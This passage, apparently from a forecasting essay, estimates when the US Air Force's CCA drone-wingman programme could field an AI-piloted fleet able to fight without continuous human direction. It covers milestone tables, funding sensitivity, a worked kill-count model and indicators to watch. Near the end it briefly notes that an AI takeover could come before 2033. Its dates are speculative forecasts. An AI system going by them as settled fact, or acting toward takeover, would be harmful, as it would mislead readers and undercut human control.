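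| Milestone | As planned | Emergency order | Faster AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First unit of 20 aircraft | July to October 2028 (mid-2028 to 2031) | December 2027 (late 2027 to early 2029) | July to October 2028 (mid-2028 to 2030) |
| 150 aircraft with software for a major war | Spring 2032 (2030 to 2036) | Mid-2030 (2029 to 2033) | Mid-2030 to mid-2031 (2030 to 2034) |
| 500 aircraft with the same software | Mid-2033 (2033 to 2041) | Late 2030 (late 2030 to 2034) | Mid-2033 (2033 to 2041) |
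| Force without continuous direction, if permitted | End of 2035 (2033 to 2045 or later) | End of 2032 (2030 to 2037) | Mid-2031 (2030 to 2037) |

The late estimate for the first unit is about 2031, which is when CCA would have one if it slowed to the typical pace of other programs.

### Which assumption matters most

Changing one assumption at a time shows how much the date for 500 aircraft depends on each.

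| Change to the planned case | Date for 500 aircraft |
|---|---|
| None | Mid-2033 |
| Software steps take half as long | Mid-2033 |
| Training takes 18 months instead of 6 | Mid-2034 |
| Every delivery slips by a year | Mid-2034 |
| Software steps take twice as long | Late 2037 |
| Spending on aircraft stays at the 2027 request of about $1.15 billion a year | Mid-2039 to mid-2041 |

The estimate depends most on funding. At $1.15 billion a year, the Air Force could buy 38 to 46 aircraft annually, so buying 500 would take 11 to 13 years of funding. At that rate, it would also miss its 2024 plan, reported by Albon, to field at least 1,000 by the late 2030s.

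The date for a force that fights without continuous direction depends most on how quickly the software advances. The software would be ready in late 2031 if each of the five remaining steps took one year, and in late 2041 if each took three. The 22-month figure comes from only three steps in one research effort, so the date for milestone 4 is the least certain in the estimate.

### Why faster design doesn't halve the wait

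Advanced AI would help more with a new aircraft than with the FQ-42 and FQ-44, whose designs mostly exist. Suppose a government starts designing a new aircraft in January 2027 and wants 500 of them. It needs four to seven years to reach first flight. It starts building a factory a year before that flight and finishes two and a half years later. Producing 500 aircraft at 225 a year takes another 2.2 years, so the whole program takes 7.7 to 10.7 years.

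If AI halved the time to first flight and changed nothing else, the total would fall by about a quarter to a third, to between 5.7 and 7.2 years. The fleet would be complete between late 2032 and early 2034. The Air Force already hopes to have 500 aircraft of the current types by then.

This estimate differs most from *AI 2027* in its assumption about factories. If AI halved every stage, including construction and production, the total would be about four to five and a half years. If AI could convert car factories in a few months, as in the scenario, the total could be even shorter.

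AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that hardware is not the bottleneck for robotic automation, because industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century. Better software could therefore put existing machines to more use. That would ease a shortage of skilled workers, which CCA's builders may well face. It would do less to ease shortages of engine parts, test stands and the factories that make them.

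Even some forecasts of rapid AI progress allow for such delays. In *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, the four largest AI companies together earn a trillion dollars a year by about 2029, yet makers of natural gas turbines, which are closely related to jet engines, still plan two to three years ahead. Until AI has visibly shortened the time it takes to build complicated factories, forecasters can reasonably assume that it won't do so for CCA factories. But a forecaster who expects superintelligence by 2030 has much less reason to trust the later dates in the table.

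### Much better software for a fleet that already exists

Once the aircraft have been built, the only remaining steps are to integrate the new software, test it and learn to use it. With weeks to several months for integration, plus time for testing and retraining, six months to a year is a sensible estimate.

Suppose each aircraft has a 10 percent chance of being shot down on each mission, so that it flies 10 missions on average. It fires one missile every fifth mission, and 30 percent of its missiles hit. A fleet of 150 would shoot down 90 enemy aircraft before it was all destroyed. If better software halved the loss rate and doubled the hit rate, the same fleet would shoot down 360, which would take 600 aircraft with the old software.

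A fleet of 500 would shoot down 1,200 enemy aircraft instead of 300. In this example, updating 150 aircraft adds more than building another 350 without the update. But the updated fleet of 150 would also fire 600 missiles instead of 300. If only 300 were available, it would shoot down 180 enemy aircraft, and two-thirds of the update's benefit would be lost.

A large fleet also makes testing faster. If three-quarters of the aircraft fly once a day, a unit of 20 needs 200 days to make the 3,000 loss-free flights that would rule out a loss rate above one in a thousand. A fleet of 150 needs 27 days, and a fleet of 500 needs eight. In practice, limited airspace and staff would slow the testing, and flights over a test range wouldn't reproduce wartime conditions.

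The upgrade is slower if the new software needs a better computer. At 10 aircraft a month, refitting 150 would take 15 months and refitting 500 would take more than four years. An air force that expects rapid progress in AI should therefore buy aircraft with spare computing power and room for new sensors, even if the first software doesn't need them.

The effect of better software depends heavily on how many aircraft the Air Force has when it arrives. Under the plan, the fleet would have 40 to 60 aircraft at the end of 2028, 150 to 260 at the end of 2030 and 500 at the end of 2032. A breakthrough in 2028 would improve a small unit, while one in 2032 could, within a year, create a force that matters in a major war. That force could fight without continuous direction if the government allowed it. Updating the software of an existing fleet is the fastest route to an AI-piloted force, and outsiders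 would see little warning because the aircraft would look the same after the update.

### Objections to the benchmark

The CCA timeline may overstate how long an AI-piloted force would take to build, because a cautious air force is developing CCA in peacetime. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) calls the American and European defense establishments "rigid, slow-moving, and woefully out of touch with reality" and argues that the United States has fallen far behind China and others in drones and robots. A country with large commercial drone factories and fewer rules might field an AI-piloted force much sooner.

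The emergency case partly answers this objection. It removes the budget limit and much of the caution, yet it brings the fleet of 500 forward by only about two and a half years, because engines, workers and testing still take time. The Air Force also accepted some risk already by ordering CCAs before either type had fired a live missile. The objection is stronger for China, whose factories and schedules outsiders can barely see. A forecaster should give real weight to the possibility that China will have such a force before the American dates.

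CCA could also be too fast a benchmark. It is a priority program with mature engines and designs that the companies had already begun, and the Air Force will set its own standard for readiness. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Paul Scharre, who studies military AI, says that warfare with large networked swarms will probably arrive "over the next several decades". He sees the US-China rivalry as a competition to adopt the technology.

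This is a good reason to use the late end of the ranges for less favored programs, and to add several years for countries that start from nothing. It matters less for the American dates, because the estimate for a first unit is for when a commander could send 20 aircraft to war, regardless of what the Air Force declares, and it already includes the time to train people. Scharre is also describing a change in how whole armed forces fight in the air, on land and at sea, which could take decades even if a fleet of 500 CCAs exists in 2033.

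The hardest objection to answer is that CCA is the wrong kind of weapon to use as a benchmark. An advanced AI, or a government using one, might choose cheap drones, missiles or cyberattack instead. *AI 2027* suggests undersea drones that follow nuclear submarines and small attack drones that need no signal, among other weapons, but no combat jets. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* expects AI to master hacking before it masters making biological weapons. A reader replying to *A 2032 Takeoff Story* argues that powerful weapons that are hard to defend against could cancel out a rival's industrial lead.

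The objection is right that forecasters can't use CCA to estimate when AI military power in general will arrive. Hacking doesn't require new aircraft, and workshops in Ukraine have produced small drones quickly. A forecaster worried about an AI takeover, for example, should not assume that one can't happen before 2033.

But cyberattacks and small drones do different jobs from CCA. A cyberattack can ground an air force for a time, but it can't patrol the sky over a strait for a month. Small drones can hold a front line but lack a jet's speed and range. CCA is still a good benchmark for fast, long-range, expensive weapons. The same method works for the others, but the slowest track is different. It is probably software for cyberattacks, and either software or permission for small drones.

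### Events that should change the estimate

Most of the useful evidence in the next two years will come from budgets, deliveries and tests. The concept phase of Increment 2 could end by May 2027, and up to six designs could go forward, according to *Up to six designs could move ahead in Air Force’s next robot-wingman effort* (Novelly, 2026). A new directive on autonomous weapons could also appear at any time. If it loosened the rule on human authority, milestone 4 would become more likely, but the software wouldn't arrive any sooner.

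| When | Event | How to change the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2027 | Congress settles the 2027 budget, and the Air Force requests money for 2028 | A request of $2 billion or more for aircraft supports 500 in about 2033. Another $1 billion points to about 2040. |
| May 2027 | Increment 2's concept phase may end | A new design that flies by mid-2029 would suggest that other programs can match CCA's speed. |
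| Summer 2027 | The Air Force chooses its main software supplier | A delay of up to six months changes little. A year's delay moves the first unit to about the start of 2029. |
| End of 2027 | The first year's deliveries are known | If there are none, move the first unit to mid-2029. |
| Mid-2028 | Kokotajlo's median date for Automated Coder | If it has arrived and software tests are coming twice as fast, use the faster-AI case. |
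| August 2028 | CCAs should be finding live aircraft with their own sensors, at 22 months a step | An earlier success shortens all the later software dates. |
| July to October 2028 | The first unit should be ready | A declaration counts in full only if ordinary crews have about 20 aircraft. If there is none by the end of 2029, use the later half of every range. |
| 2029 to 2030 | AI may begin to speed up factories | If a jet engine maker doubles its output within a year, the production dates are too late. |
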